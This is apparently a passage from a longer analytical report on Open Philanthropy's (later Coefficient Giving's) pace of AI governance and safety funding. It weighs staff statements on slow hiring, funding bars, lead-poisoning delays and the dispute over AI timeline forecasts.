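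In his first review as sole author, in May 2023, Berger expressed no regret about pace. He wrote that longtermist spending had been limited mainly by the size and number of opportunities for productive grants. About 70% of all funding through 2022 had gone to global health and wellbeing, and 30% to the longtermist portfolio, later renamed Global Catastrophic Risks. The organisation had planned to hire more than 30 people in a year and had hired 38. A reader in mid-2023 would have concluded that the funder had spent about as much on catastrophic risks as it sensibly could, but Berger gave a different account ten months later.

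### Too few grantmakers, 2019 to 2022

In the review of March 2024, Berger wrote that the organisation had hired "too slowly" for its work on global catastrophic risks. Grantmaking across the GCR portfolio had grown more than seven times between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff had only doubled. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

7 ÷ 2 = 3.5,

so each person was handling at least 3.5 times as much grantmaking as three years before. As yearly rates, grantmaking nearly doubled each year (the cube root of 7 is about 1.9) and the staff grew by about a quarter (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26).

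If the sevenfold growth is in dollars, each person handled about 3.5 times as much money. But Berger gave no dollar amounts, and the published ones are hard to reconcile with his multiple. The portfolio's 2019 grants included $55 million for CSET, and seven times that sum alone is $385 million. Together with the $350 million that Open Philanthropy allocated in 2022 to charities recommended by GiveWell, that would exceed the roughly $650 million it recommended for all causes that year. Berger probably counted something else, such as the money paid out each year, the number of grants, or a total without the CSET award. If he counted grants, the workload per person grew even more than the dollar reading suggests, because a small grant can take nearly as much investigating as a large one.

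The multiple also can't be applied to AI governance. By date of commitment, governance funding fell from over $50 million in 2019 to between $23 million and $30 million in 2022. Excluding the grant to CSET, the largest grantee, it rose more than tenfold, from under $2 million. That funding grew faster than the portfolio did, so the governance grantmakers were probably at least as stretched as their colleagues, though Berger published no staff numbers for their team.

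More money per employee isn't a fault in itself. In his letter of March 2026, which Coefficient Giving published with a chart comparing itself to other philanthropies, Berger was proud that his organisation moved more money and made more grants per employee than most funders of its size, and he wanted to keep that ratio. His complaint in 2024 was that it had too few staff to take all the opportunities that appeared as AI risk became a public subject "over the last couple of years". The slow hiring dates from 2019 to 2022, but much of its effect came in 2023 and early 2024, when there was suddenly more to fund.

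Berger gave other signs of the problem. Until January 2024, the four most senior GCR leaders had all been at the organisation a long time, three of them for at least eight years. He took this to mean that it had not made enough room for new leaders. He also nearly failed to hire Howie Lempel, an early employee who returned after seven years away and then ran all the GCR work. Berger would not have known that Lempel might be available if Muehlhauser had not told him.

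He named two causes. One was a "careful and intense" hiring process, which he thought had served the organisation well in many respects. The other, which was outside its control, was that other funders had neglected these risks for so long that there were few experienced people to recruit. The second is a weaker defence than it looks, because the main funder of a small field strongly influences how many experienced people it contains. But people take years to gain experience, so a decision in 2021 to hire faster would still have met a shortage.

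The same review contains Berger's most favourable judgment of the earlier work. He wrote that many grantees were "well-prepared" for the policy debate of 2023 because the organisation had supported researchers and policy experts since 2015. He thought that without that support, fewer people with relevant experience would have been able to help and policymakers would have acted more slowly. As evidence, he listed events in which grantees took part, including Britain's summit, the American executive order and a first dialogue on AI safety between scientists from China and the United States. He described the funder's part in the year's developments as "sometimes modest".

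Both judgments can be right. Grantees can be ready because of grants made years earlier, while the funder has too few staff to help new groups start when interest in the subject grows quickly. The claim about readiness is harder to check. Grantees' attendance at the summits shows that they were useful to somebody, but not how much more a larger programme would have achieved, which Berger didn't try to estimate.

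### A higher bar and a larger budget

Berger also reported on a review of priorities that began at the end of 2022. Open Philanthropy decided to keep the higher funding bar it had set for GCR grants after FTX collapsed, but also to try to double its GCR spending over the next few years. These aims seem to conflict, since a higher bar would normally reduce spending.

The funder's assumption of logarithmic returns, which puts the value of the last dollar in a field at k/F, reconciles them. Here k stands for how much useful work there is to fund. A funder with a bar of b keeps giving until k/F has fallen to b, which means that it wants the field to have

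F = k ÷ b

dollars from all sources. It then supplies whatever others don't.

In an invented example, a funder thinks the field should have $100 million a year at its current bar. It expects others to give $60 million, so it gives $40 million. Then the others stop giving, and the funder raises its bar by a quarter. It now thinks the field should have only $100 million ÷ 1.25 = $80 million, but it has to provide all of it, so its spending doubles even though its standards have risen. The loss of the Future Fund had roughly this effect on Open Philanthropy's calculations.

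Berger estimated that the set of global catastrophic risk opportunities above Open Philanthropy's funding bar had been growing by around 50% a year, as more people came to work on these risks. At that rate it would double in about 1.7 years without Open Philanthropy lowering its bar. It would need to grow by only 26% a year to double in three years, so the plan could survive a considerable slowdown, and he saw preliminary signs of one. If growth stopped, the organisation would have to lower its bar or move the money to other causes, and it had not decided which.

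Public interest in AI had grown, but other philanthropists were still giving little. New laws, summits and safety institutes had widened the range of policies that governments would consider, so grants were more likely to have an effect. Rapid technical progress had also raised Berger's own estimate of what was at stake, though some of his colleagues had already expected that pace.

Many global health opportunities are close to Open Philanthropy's funding bar, so a small rise in the bar rules out many of them. The fall in the organisation's assets therefore affected its global health giving more than its giving on global catastrophic risks, and led it to cut yearly giving to GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million, the 2020 level.

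Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar partly because Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some GCR funding in the FTX era. His example was a grant to buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford. The grant would not have met the new bar, and he regretted not opposing it because of the damage it did to the reputation of others. He added that if none of a funder's grants look worse after expected funding drops by half, the funder wasn't spending aggressively enough before. So Berger thought Open Philanthropy had spent some money too loosely in 2022 and had also missed grants for lack of staff. Both could be true, because an overstretched team with a growing budget may well overpay for proposals that arrive and miss those it would have to seek out.

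Berger applied the logarithmic rule only to future spending. Applied to the past, it would support the critics, because AI governance outside two grantees received only a few million dollars a year until 2021. When F is that small, k/F, the marginal value of funding, is large. But k may also have been small if few people were able to do the work. The formula also can't represent grants that do harm, because a logarithm always rises with funding. The risk of harm was Muehlhauser's main reason for caution in 2020, so the formula can't be used to determine whether that caution did more good than harm.

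### The lesson from lead poisoning

The fullest admission of delay in any of the reviews concerns lead poisoning, not AI. Lead poisoning affects about half the children in low- and middle-income countries, if it is defined as a blood lead level at which the World Health Organization recommends action.

Open Philanthropy had considered lead as a possible cause to fund since 2019, and it commissioned a report from Rethink Priorities that came out in 2021. Staff reasoned that GiveWell, which was already making grants in the area, had the problem covered. In July 2022 James Snowden, who had led GiveWell's work on lead, joined Open Philanthropy and brought the grants with him. Open Philanthropy spent the next nine months on further investigations, which kept confirming the case for acting. In March 2023 it was about to look for someone to run a lead programme, but held off because the review of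 priorities had left its budgets uncertain. Lead got its own budget six months later. Between the 2021 report and the launch of the programme, Open Philanthropy made three lead grants.

Berger wrote that each decision had seemed reasonable on its own, but that together they made a "painfully long delay". Each time, the staff had chosen to wait for more information, which he called an understandable mistake. He concluded more generally that the organisation should act on its most promising opportunities while it was still investigating, even at the risk of having to retreat later. He thought the danger of such omissions would grow with the organisation's size. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS much the same, adding that "uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction".

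Nobody at the organisation has published the same argument about AI governance, but all three reasons for delay have parallels there. The belief that GiveWell was covering work on lead resembles the forecast that the Future Fund would give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. The wish for more research resembles the search for strategic clarity. An uncertain budget also held up new GCR commitments in late 2022, as Karnofsky explained when he announced the pause.

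Grants to reduce lead exposure are a poor comparison for AI governance grants because more research was less likely to reverse the case for them. Nobody thought that removing lead from paint or spices might make children sicker, so research could only show that the work was somewhat better or worse than other uses of the money. That was seldom worth a four-year wait. Research on a grant towards tighter regulation of AI might have shown that success would do harm. In Muehlhauser's example, knowing in advance whether it would do harm doubled a grant's value.

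That objection justifies caution about particular policies, but not slow hiring. An extra grantmaker in 2020 would not have committed the funder to any policy, and could have spent time on the research the funder said it needed. The lesson from lead applies most clearly to hiring, if it applies to AI governance at all.

### Technical safety and information security

In March 2025 Berger made the only criticism of a spending total in these reviews. Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and he called that rate "too slow". He thought the organisation should have expanded this work earlier and was now catching up.

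He gave two reasons. First, it had been hard to find qualified senior people, and a search for an experienced outsider to lead the programme had failed. Second, the organisation had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants and had been slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more productive. The second reason, that staff had looked at the area and undervalued it, is unusual in this literature.

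Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical programme in late 2024, gave a similar explanation in a forum comment. He said a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. Unlike Berger, he also said that when the team tried to find out what it was missing, it was surprised at how few excellent grants were ready to make. More staff might therefore have had to help create projects, which takes longer than approving them.

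Later events suggest that much of the limit had been inside the organisation. The technical team published a detailed call for proposals and simplified its approval process. Its giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to Berger's letter of March 2026. (He had earlier put the 2024 figure at roughly $50 million.) Since the field could take more than three times as much money in 2025, it could probably have taken more in 2024. But technical research had also become easier to do well as the models improved, so the field could not have used all of the increase in 2024, and could have used even less of it before 2023.

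Berger's second admission that March concerned AI information security, which includes protecting the trained parameters, or "weights", of advanced models from theft. The organisation had recognised its importance early, but in recent years nobody on the staff had clearly been responsible for it, and Berger thought the organisation had "probably" been too slow to hire someone. The subject lies between policy and engineering, and is the closest the review comes to governance. A subject can go unfunded in this way without anyone deciding against it, because nobody has the job of looking for grants to make.

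The review of 2025 contains news about AI governance but no judgment of past spending on it. The governance team had issued its first request for proposals, on six subjects, in 2024, while other parts of the longtermist portfolio had been running open calls since at least 2022. Berger called the year's progress on policy disappointing and wondered whether safety advocates had helped provoke the backlash against regulation, but he didn't connect this with how much the funder had given or when.

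### Statements since the change of name

By late 2025 the organisation was describing its early AI work to a wider audience, mostly as a success. In *Four Lessons From $4 Billion in Impact-focused Giving*, an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger used AI safety and housing reform as his two examples of building a field from almost nothing. He then wrote that some of the organisation's largest regrets were "not investing in neglected areas sooner". His example was lead poisoning, though a reader who saw the quotation alone might think it was about AI, which he had just presented as a case where the organisation did invest early. He also gave biosecurity as a mixed case, since the organisation had supported that field before COVID-19 and the response to the pandemic was still poor.

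Two other statements from the organisation are easy to misread in the same way. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), which renamed the AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI", described governments and civil society as slow to respond to AI progress. It did not comment on the funder's own speed, and promised to keep the same high bar. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* called total funding in the field "still too low". That refers to money from all donors at the time of writing, and the organisation was asking others to give, arguing that their dollars could do two to five times as much good as Good Ventures' last dollars.

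Berger's letter of March 2026 has the most direct official explanation of why the first AI grants were small. The organisation had mainly funded training programmes and young research centres, he wrote, and it was "bottlenecked at first by both a lack of talent and strategic clarity". He offered this as background to a success, under the heading "Early bets compound". His example was MATS, a training programme for technical safety researchers that grew from a small first grant. (Berger's wife now works there, as he notes in the letter.)

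This is the fourth account of what limited the work. In 2020, Muehlhauser named the supply of opportunities and his staff's time. Berger named opportunities in 2023, too few staff in 2024, and talent and strategic clarity in 2026, where "talent" seems to mean people to fund. The accounts are consistent if each describes a different stage, as the words "at first" suggest. But in that case, the 2026 explanation covers roughly the years just after 2015 and does not explain why the governance programme, outside its two largest grantees, was still committing only a few million dollars a year in 2021.

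Berger's remark about compounding also has an implication he didn't pursue. The more confident a funder is that its early grants compounded, the more it should wish it had made more of them, unless there was nobody else to fund. Suppose, as an illustration, that the capacity a grant creates grows by 50% a year, the rate at which Berger thought GCR opportunities had been growing. Capacity created in 2018 would be about five times as large by 2022 (1.5^4 ≈ 5.06), while capacity created by the same grant in 2021 would have grown by only half. Few early grants grow like that, however, and a funder that looks back at its successes will overestimate the rate.

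Berger also wrote in the letter that helping to create new organisations takes far more work per dollar at first than enlarging existing ones, but can bring larger benefits later. For some of Open Philanthropy's best grants, staff had to recruit a founder before there was anything to fund. A team short of time will tend to postpone this work, which makes the 2024 verdict on hiring more serious. The loss from slow hiring between 2019 and 2022 may therefore consist largely of groups that were never founded, which can't be counted from a grants database or an annual review.

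He warned that because of this choice, AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, but it did. In a post that September, Coefficient Giving said it expected to commit nearly three times as much as in 2025. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking explained how the staff had sped up. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation to approval, whereas investigations used to take one to three months. Most of the organisation's GCR grants of over $20 million date from 2026.

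Some of the old slowness was therefore procedural, and the organisation could change its procedures when it thought a grant was urgent. It is less clear that it could have done so safely in 2020, because fast approval suits a famous mathematician or a grantee with a long record better than it suits an untested policy group whose success might do harm.

The post also argues for funding organisations early because they need "calendar time" to hire and make plans, so money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years. The same reasoning applies to past grants. A policy group that received its first substantial grant in 2020 rather than mid-2022 would have had about three years to prepare for 2023 instead of one. The post does not draw this conclusion, and instead praises Muehlhauser and two colleagues for "prescient" work on these problems long before others noticed them.

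Even with faster procedures, staff time was still the main limit on growth in September 2026, two and a half years after Berger had hoped that new hires would soon let the team catch up. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from the same organisation in May, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and one hire fewer usually meant that this money would go unspent for another year. The organisation routinely hired fewer people in each round than it had planned to.

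One reader found this hard to believe, named five groups that could each use another $10 million at once, and asked why, if money was idle, it was not sent to them. A member of the organisation's AI staff replied that some groups want to avoid depending on one funder, that some extra spending would do good but fall below the organisation's bar for funding, and that nobody had time to reassess every grantee every few months. The objection still has some force, because enlarging known groups takes little staff time, while finding founders takes a great deal. The staff member explained that the new hires would mostly work on finding founders.

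Berger was less reserved in an interview with Smith, of the news site Semafor, published in September 2026. He said the early AI bets had "aged really well" and looked "quite prescient". He argued that philanthropy should pay for expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly because regulators can later hire the people it has trained. When Smith raised the example of Redwood Research, a technical group that helped OpenAI analyse a hack of the developer site Hugging Face by AI agents, Berger answered that such infrastructure would clearly not exist without philanthropic support. He expressed no regret about timing, but recalled that he had once been a bit sceptical of the AI work. In his letter, he also described doubting that it was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed.

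### The verdicts side by side

The table lists each judgment with the part of the organisation's work and the years to which it applies.

| Source | Portfolio | Period | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger, May 2023 | Longtermist (now GCR) | Up to 2022 | No criticism of pace | Too few and too small opportunities limited spending |
| Berger, March 2024 | GCR | 2019–2022, with effects into 2024 | Hired too slowly | Demanding hiring process; few experienced candidates |
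| Berger, March 2024 | AI grantees | 2015–2023 | Well prepared for the policy debate | Support since 2015 |
| Berger, March 2024 | Lead poisoning | 2019–2023 | Should have done more sooner | Waited for more information |
| Berger, March 2025 | Technical AI safety | 2024 and somewhat before | Spent too slowly | Hard to hire senior staff; undervalued the research |
| Berger, March 2025 | AI information security | "Recent years" | Probably hired too slowly | Nobody clearly responsible |
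| Berger, late 2025 | Neglected areas in general | Not stated | Regrets not investing sooner | Missed chances, with lead as the example |
| Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | AI safety and security | From 2015 | Early bets compounded | Talent and strategic clarity were scarce at first |
| Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | AI and biosecurity | 2026 | Staff time limits growth | Hiring has not kept up with plans |
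| Smith's interview with Berger, September 2026 | AI | Early grants | Aged really well | Events have borne out the predictions |

Open Philanthropy does not say in any of these statements that its funding for AI governance before 2023 was too small. Its judgment about spending concerns technical research in 2024, while the judgment that extends back before 2023 is about staff and covers governance only as one part of the GCR portfolio. The claim that Berger admitted the funder underspent on AI policy before ChatGPT mistakenly combines these two judgments.

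Berger didn't say that the amount spent on governance was right, either. He has praised the decision to start early and the readiness of the grantees, but a funder could be right about both and still have given far too little. He also didn't explain why he judged the spending total for technical safety but not the one for governance. Perhaps he thought the governance total was about right, or that there weren't enough talent and ideas to absorb more.

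### The audience for the reviews

The reviews also have practical purposes, which affect how far to trust each kind of statement. The reviews of 2024 and 2025 both end with job openings and an offer of $5,000 to anyone who refers a successful candidate. In his 2026 letter, Berger urged readers to apply and said he hoped to add about 70 staff that year. An admission that the organisation hired too slowly suits an advertisement for jobs. Similarly, he regretted the low spending on technical safety just after describing an open call that would distribute at least $40 million for it.

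Donors are the other audience. The 2025 review invites people who want advice on giving $1 million or more a year to get in touch. By the time of the Semafor interview, much more money was at stake. Smith cited an estimate that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and expected Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for them. That prospect gave Smith, as chief executive, a strong reason to describe the early grants as prescient.

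Berger's admissions deserve more trust than his praise. He didn't need to reveal that a search for a senior hire had failed, that nobody had been in charge of information security, or that he had let through a grant that others could mock as a castle for altruists. His account of the delay on lead includes dates that an outsider can check against the published grants. His claims that bets "aged well" lack such detail, and he chose the examples after he knew how they had turned out.

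Berger also had a reason to be discreet about governance funding. When he wrote the 2024 review, journalists and other critics were suggesting that Open Philanthropy had too much influence on the AI debate. He responded in the review by stressing that grantees disagreed with one another and that he would welcome more funders. If he had added that the organisation should have spent more on AI policy in earlier years, those critics could have quoted him. There is no sign that this affected what he wrote, but it makes his silence about the earlier spending weaker evidence that he was satisfied with it.

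## Judgments by individual Open Philanthropy staff

In forum threads and job advertisements, people who worked at Open Philanthropy have often been blunter about its early pace than Berger was in the annual reviews. They mostly blame a shortage of grantmakers, whereas critics mostly argue that the organisation's leaders saw little reason to hurry because they expected advanced AI to arrive late. The plainest admission about AI governance in particular concerns hiring and comes from Muehlhauser, who ran that programme.

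### The charge about forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of Open Philanthropy's technical grantees. On 20 December 2025, he asked insiders to correct his account of the funder's history. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) charged that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had badly misjudged when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to kill everyone. He believed these misjudgments had controlled the funding.

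Yudkowsky's main example was a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which gave a 50% chance that transformative AI would arrive within about thirty years. He also cited Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which put that risk at around 5%. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him in person that MIRI should expect grant decisions to rest on roughly those views.

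He also said he would change his mind if someone showed that, before ChatGPT, a person with a forecast shorter than thirty years or an estimate of ruin above 10% had real power over substantial sums, or that the organisation had put its reputation behind such views. Staff who merely voiced them would not count. In a comment collected in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he explained that he chose this cut-off because ChatGPT had changed which opinions would lower a person's status.

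Cotra's method was simple in outline. She assumed that transformative AI arrives once somebody can afford enough computation to train it. If R is the computation needed with the knowledge of 2020, and A(t) is how many times more efficient algorithms have become by year t, then the forecast is the first year in which

affordable computation ≥ R ÷ A(t).

Cotra estimated R, the computation needed to train a transformative AI model, from six comparisons. They ranged from about 10^28 operations, based on what a person learns in a lifetime, to about 10^41, based on the whole course of animal evolution. Those figures differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the answer depended heavily on how much weight she gave each comparison. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put parameters he found more plausible into the same spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied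 that if one method yields 2030 or 2050 equally well, people are choosing parameters to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

### What people at the funder believed

Yudkowsky was largely right about what Open Philanthropy had believed. Replying to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on the forum LessWrong, a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a thirty-year median and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised the organisation's views around 2020. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, then gave his own figures. The table compares them with the other forecasts people brought up.

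| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord and colleagues, Oxford | 2017 | AI as capable as people in general (AGI) | Eight medians between 2024 and 2079, with 2034 in the middle |
| Yudkowsky | 2017 | AI kills everyone | Even-odds bet on its happening by 2030, not wholly serious |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | Median of about 2050 |
| Karnofsky | November 2021 | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060, two in three by 2100 |
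| Karnofsky | December 2025 | Transformative AI | Over 50% by about 2031 |

Karnofsky's median forecast in 2021 was a decade later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that the leaders who disagreed with Cotra tended to expect a longer wait. Karnofsky conceded that his forecast might have been a bad one, depending on how foreseeable the later change was. He added that few people had made comparably specific predictions that proved better, though he thought Kokotajlo had been more correct than he was in one exchange.

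The Oxford researchers had much shorter forecasts than Yudkowsky supposed. Their forecasts clustered around 2034, and this wasn't a product of the discussion, because Ord had asked each participant to plot a full probability curve without seeing the others' curves. But the researchers worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a grantee of Open Philanthropy, and did not decide what Open Philanthropy funded, so their forecasts are weak evidence of the funder's views. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report implied, but he called this a subjective impression. A participant in the LessWrong thread described a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the funder took short forecasts seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that openness would persuade others that AI was important without persuading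 them that it was dangerous.

The forecasts concern different events. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year. Software could become dangerous, or need government attention, well before then, so someone who accepted Cotra's median could still have wanted policy work ready by the 2020s.

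Open Philanthropy staff were more pessimistic about AI risk than Carlsmith's figure suggests. Karnofsky wrote in August 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Muehlhauser was gloomier, writing in *lukeprog's quick takes* that since 2010 his own reading of the arguments had been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power. He was more agnostic after taking other people's views into account.

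Muehlhauser's statement is directly relevant to Yudkowsky's test because he led the governance grantmaking from about 2019, and the responsible officer's judgment usually counted most. So someone who thought ruin was likely did have power over substantial sums before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky could answer that Muehlhauser published the statement years later, when it was easier for him to say, and that it is about how great the danger is, not when it will come.

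### From forecasts to grants

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, another grantee, argued that the long forecasts mostly did not change the grants. Many staff thought a funder could do more good in worlds where AI arrived early and the danger was high, so they chose grants with those worlds in mind. Shlegeris cited a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky wrote that the chance of AI arriving within twenty years was an important reason for ranking it so highly, though he would probably have worked on it anyway.

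His broader claim was that most of the AI safety money went to projects aimed at scenarios with higher risk and shorter timelines than Yudkowsky's figures imply. This is hard to check. He said he was unsure how to measure it, and the grants database doesn't record which scenario a grant was meant for.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that a funder attracts people who write papers to suit its view when it tells applicants it expects AI to be many years off and probably survivable, but would like some papers just in case. The researcher from Berkeley remembered the opposite problem, when someone at Open Philanthropy refused to tell the group their own view on a question for fear that grantees would adapt their opinions. The researcher found this frustrating, and acknowledged that some grantees may have conformed anyway.

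MIRI's funding is a better test, because Yudkowsky knew that case best. One participant recalled that Open Philanthropy's write-up of an early grant to MIRI gave a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and that Open Philanthropy chose the bottom of it because of the signal a larger sum would send. That decision was about reputation, so a different forecast might not have changed it. In February 2020, the year of Cotra's forecast, MIRI received over $6 million. Long forecasts evidently didn't prevent the group most opposed to them from getting funding, though they may have affected how much it received.

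Karnofsky replied mainly by distinguishing good predictions from good decisions. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a share and how to hedge the risk, but doesn't need a precise distribution for its future price. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years, and whether it was already doing those things.

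This is a good argument for acting, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. Suppose, as an illustration, that early grants are worth 100 units if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and 20 units if it arrives later, when newer work would have replaced most of them. At a 10% chance of early arrival their expected value is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 units,

and at a 50% chance it is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 units.

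Under Open Philanthropy's logarithmic rule, the amount of money a field should have rises in proportion to the value of the work in it. A funder with the same bar would therefore want a little over twice as much money in the field at a forecast of 50% as at 10%. It would want five times as much if the early grants were worthless in the later case, and the forecast would make no difference if they kept all their value. Karnofsky's range was wide enough that a large error in the budget could go unnoticed, even if every grant was well chosen.

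Some critics, he wrote, had wanted the organisation to maximise its spending and to fund generously anything that could plausibly absorb money. He did not wish it had done more of this, even assuming AGI was a year away. He is right that a higher spending target would not have created good projects. The researcher from Berkeley also recalled that few projects aimed at changing public opinion about the risk were ready for funding in 2020. But the organisation's other staff later complained that they had too little time to look for projects, so the small number they saw is weaker evidence that few existed.

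Neither side of this exchange discussed a particular policy grant. Yudkowsky's complaints concerned MIRI and what the funder told the public. The only connection to governance is Karnofsky's remark that many people with the shortest forecasts had wanted less effort on policy and more money for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If he remembers correctly, a funder that had adopted both the forecasts and the priorities of those people would have had fewer policy experts to offer governments in 2023.

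Karnofsky named nobody, and he was defending his own record. (He now works at the AI company Anthropic, where, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he helps design its policy for managing risks as its models grow more capable.) His remark is still plausible, since somebody who expects AGI in five years may doubt that a new policy institute will matter in time. Muehlhauser has since argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks, such as the network of AI safety institutes and controls on chip exports, came from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. He too has a programme to defend, but if he is right, the people Karnofsky described should have taken their short forecasts as a reason to start more policy work sooner.

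Forecasts also fail to explain the caution about governance because Muehlhauser took the danger as seriously as almost anyone at a large funder, yet his programme grew slowly outside its two largest grantees. He was unsure which policies would help and which would do harm, and shorter timelines would not resolve that uncertainty.

### Governance: the team that should have grown by 2021

Muehlhauser explained how that doubt affected his team in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), an online question session that October that advertised more than twenty jobs. Asked why the two AI teams were hiring now rather than earlier, he said that for a few years his team had been very unclear about its strategy. Its priorities shifted quickly, he said, and it seemed risky to hire people for roles that might vanish through no fault of their own.

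"In retrospect, this was a mistake," he wrote, and he wished he had started growing the team by 2021 at the latest. By 2022 there was so much to do, and he had time for so little of it, that he had to hire despite the risk. Two private hiring rounds brought in Alex Lawsen, Trevor Levin and Julian Hazell. In October 2023 everyone on the team was still overbooked and constantly turning down opportunities.

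Muehlhauser's statement addresses whether Open Philanthropy moved too slowly on AI governance more directly than any other staff statement. On hiring, Berger blamed a demanding recruitment process and a shortage of experienced candidates in the 2024 review, whereas Muehlhauser blamed a decision not to recruit, which he traced to the lack of strategic clarity. That lack of clarity therefore kept the team too small to look for more grants or to study the strategic questions that were holding it back, in addition to ruling out some grants, as he had explained in 2020.

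His reason for waiting was considerate towards potential hires, but not strong. Grantmakers whose subject falls out of favour can usually assess grants in a neighbouring one, and several of the organisation's teams were short of staff. He could also have told candidates about the risk and let them decide.

In the recruiting post of May 2026 for Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser wrote that four of his team's generalists had joined straight from university or during or soon after graduate school, and that all four moved large sums and contributed to strategy within eighteen months. On that schedule, someone hired at the start of 2021 would have been fully useful by mid-2022. This also makes the shortage of experienced candidates a weaker excuse for not filling generalist posts. The comparison is limited because the team had much more money and many more applicants in 2023 than in 2021, and Muehlhauser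 added that it can take on only so many beginners before it needs more managers. Another participant noted that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford, so the pool was narrower than "recent graduates" suggests.

Muehlhauser does not appear to have said publicly whether governance funding before 2023 grew fast enough. His regret is about staffing from 2021 onward, so it doesn't cover 2016 to 2020. He also didn't estimate what a larger team would have funded. The opportunities he was turning down in October 2023 came after the surge of interest in AI, so we can't infer from them how many there had been two years earlier.

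Eli Rose, who worked on the team that funds efforts to bring people into the field, also said in the question session that his team would probably have hired nobody in past rounds without the top one to three candidates. A colleague who had run about four rounds agreed. This is evidence that good candidates were scarce only if the hiring standard was right, and Rose tentatively guessed that it had been somewhat too high. He thought teams that were very unsure of their strategy tended to set it high because they wanted people with many different skills. About two weeks before applications closed, the governance team had roughly twice as many applicants as the technical team, which had 53. So the supply of candidates was probably less of a problem for governance than for technical work, at least by then.

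### Technical safety and recruitment into the field

The technical safety programme had a different staffing problem, turnover, which Cotra described in a recruiting post for Open Philanthropy in October 2023. Daniel Dewey ran the programme at first, Catherine Olsson had joined by around 2019, and Nick Beckstead later led them both, but all three left for other roles in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants and Asya Bergal the smaller ones, and for a time nobody was in charge of the whole programme. Cotra moved from research to grantmaking in autumn 2022 and almost immediately had to spend all her time on rescue grants to people who had lost their funding when the Future Fund collapsed. She could not run a normal programme until late January 2023.

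Open Philanthropy therefore lost both staff time and a partner because of the Future Fund, which Beckstead helped to run. Bergal's roles show how few people did this work anywhere. Around 2021 she chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, spent half her time on Open Philanthropy's technical grants, and joined its team for bringing people into the field.

Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount in 2023 by the time she wrote, and that this could easily double with more staff. Her $25 million figure is lower than the $39.6 million of technical grants counted from the database, a total that includes some money for training researchers. She also noted that giving in 2022 and 2023 was much larger than in the several years before, although fewer full-time staff worked on it than between 2015 and 2021.

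Technical grants grew while the team shrank, which counts against the view that staff numbers determined spending. This was presumably because a few large grants to established groups take little time. A shortage of grantmakers therefore explains a lack of new groups better than it explains a low dollar total. Favaloro later reported a shortage of excellent technical grants, but only over the previous year or two. His remark and Cotra's both concern technical work, and neither shows how many governance projects were waiting for money.

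The clearest early regret about hiring comes from Claire Zabel, who led a third team, which recruits people into work on long-run risks. In 2022, while the Future Fund was still running, she wrote that she should have hired more people, more quickly, with less certainty that each would suit the job, and been readier to part ways if it didn't work out. She had also been slow to move from scrutinising familiar grantees to creating new opportunities, and had asked applicants for too much information for too long. She attributed part of this to discomfort, such as fear for her reputation if an uncertain grant went badly.

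Zabel's team was not overstretched in the way Berger described, as the amount it committed per person showed no upward trend. It committed about $17 million in 2019, when Zabel had just taken over, $26 million in 2020 with three people, and $60 million in 2021 with four, or about $17 million, $9 million and $15 million per person. Zabel still wanted more staff. She thought the best tenth of her grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, so finding a few more of the best could matter more than increasing the total.

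Some of her reasoning was soon out of date. She had concluded that most of what her team wanted to fund would clear the funding bar, so careful evaluation was no longer worth much time, but within a year the Future Fund had collapsed and the bar had risen. Her regret about hiring still holds, because a team that must choose more carefully also needs people. That regret was not a judgment about governance grantmaking, though governance groups drew on many of the people her grants helped to train.

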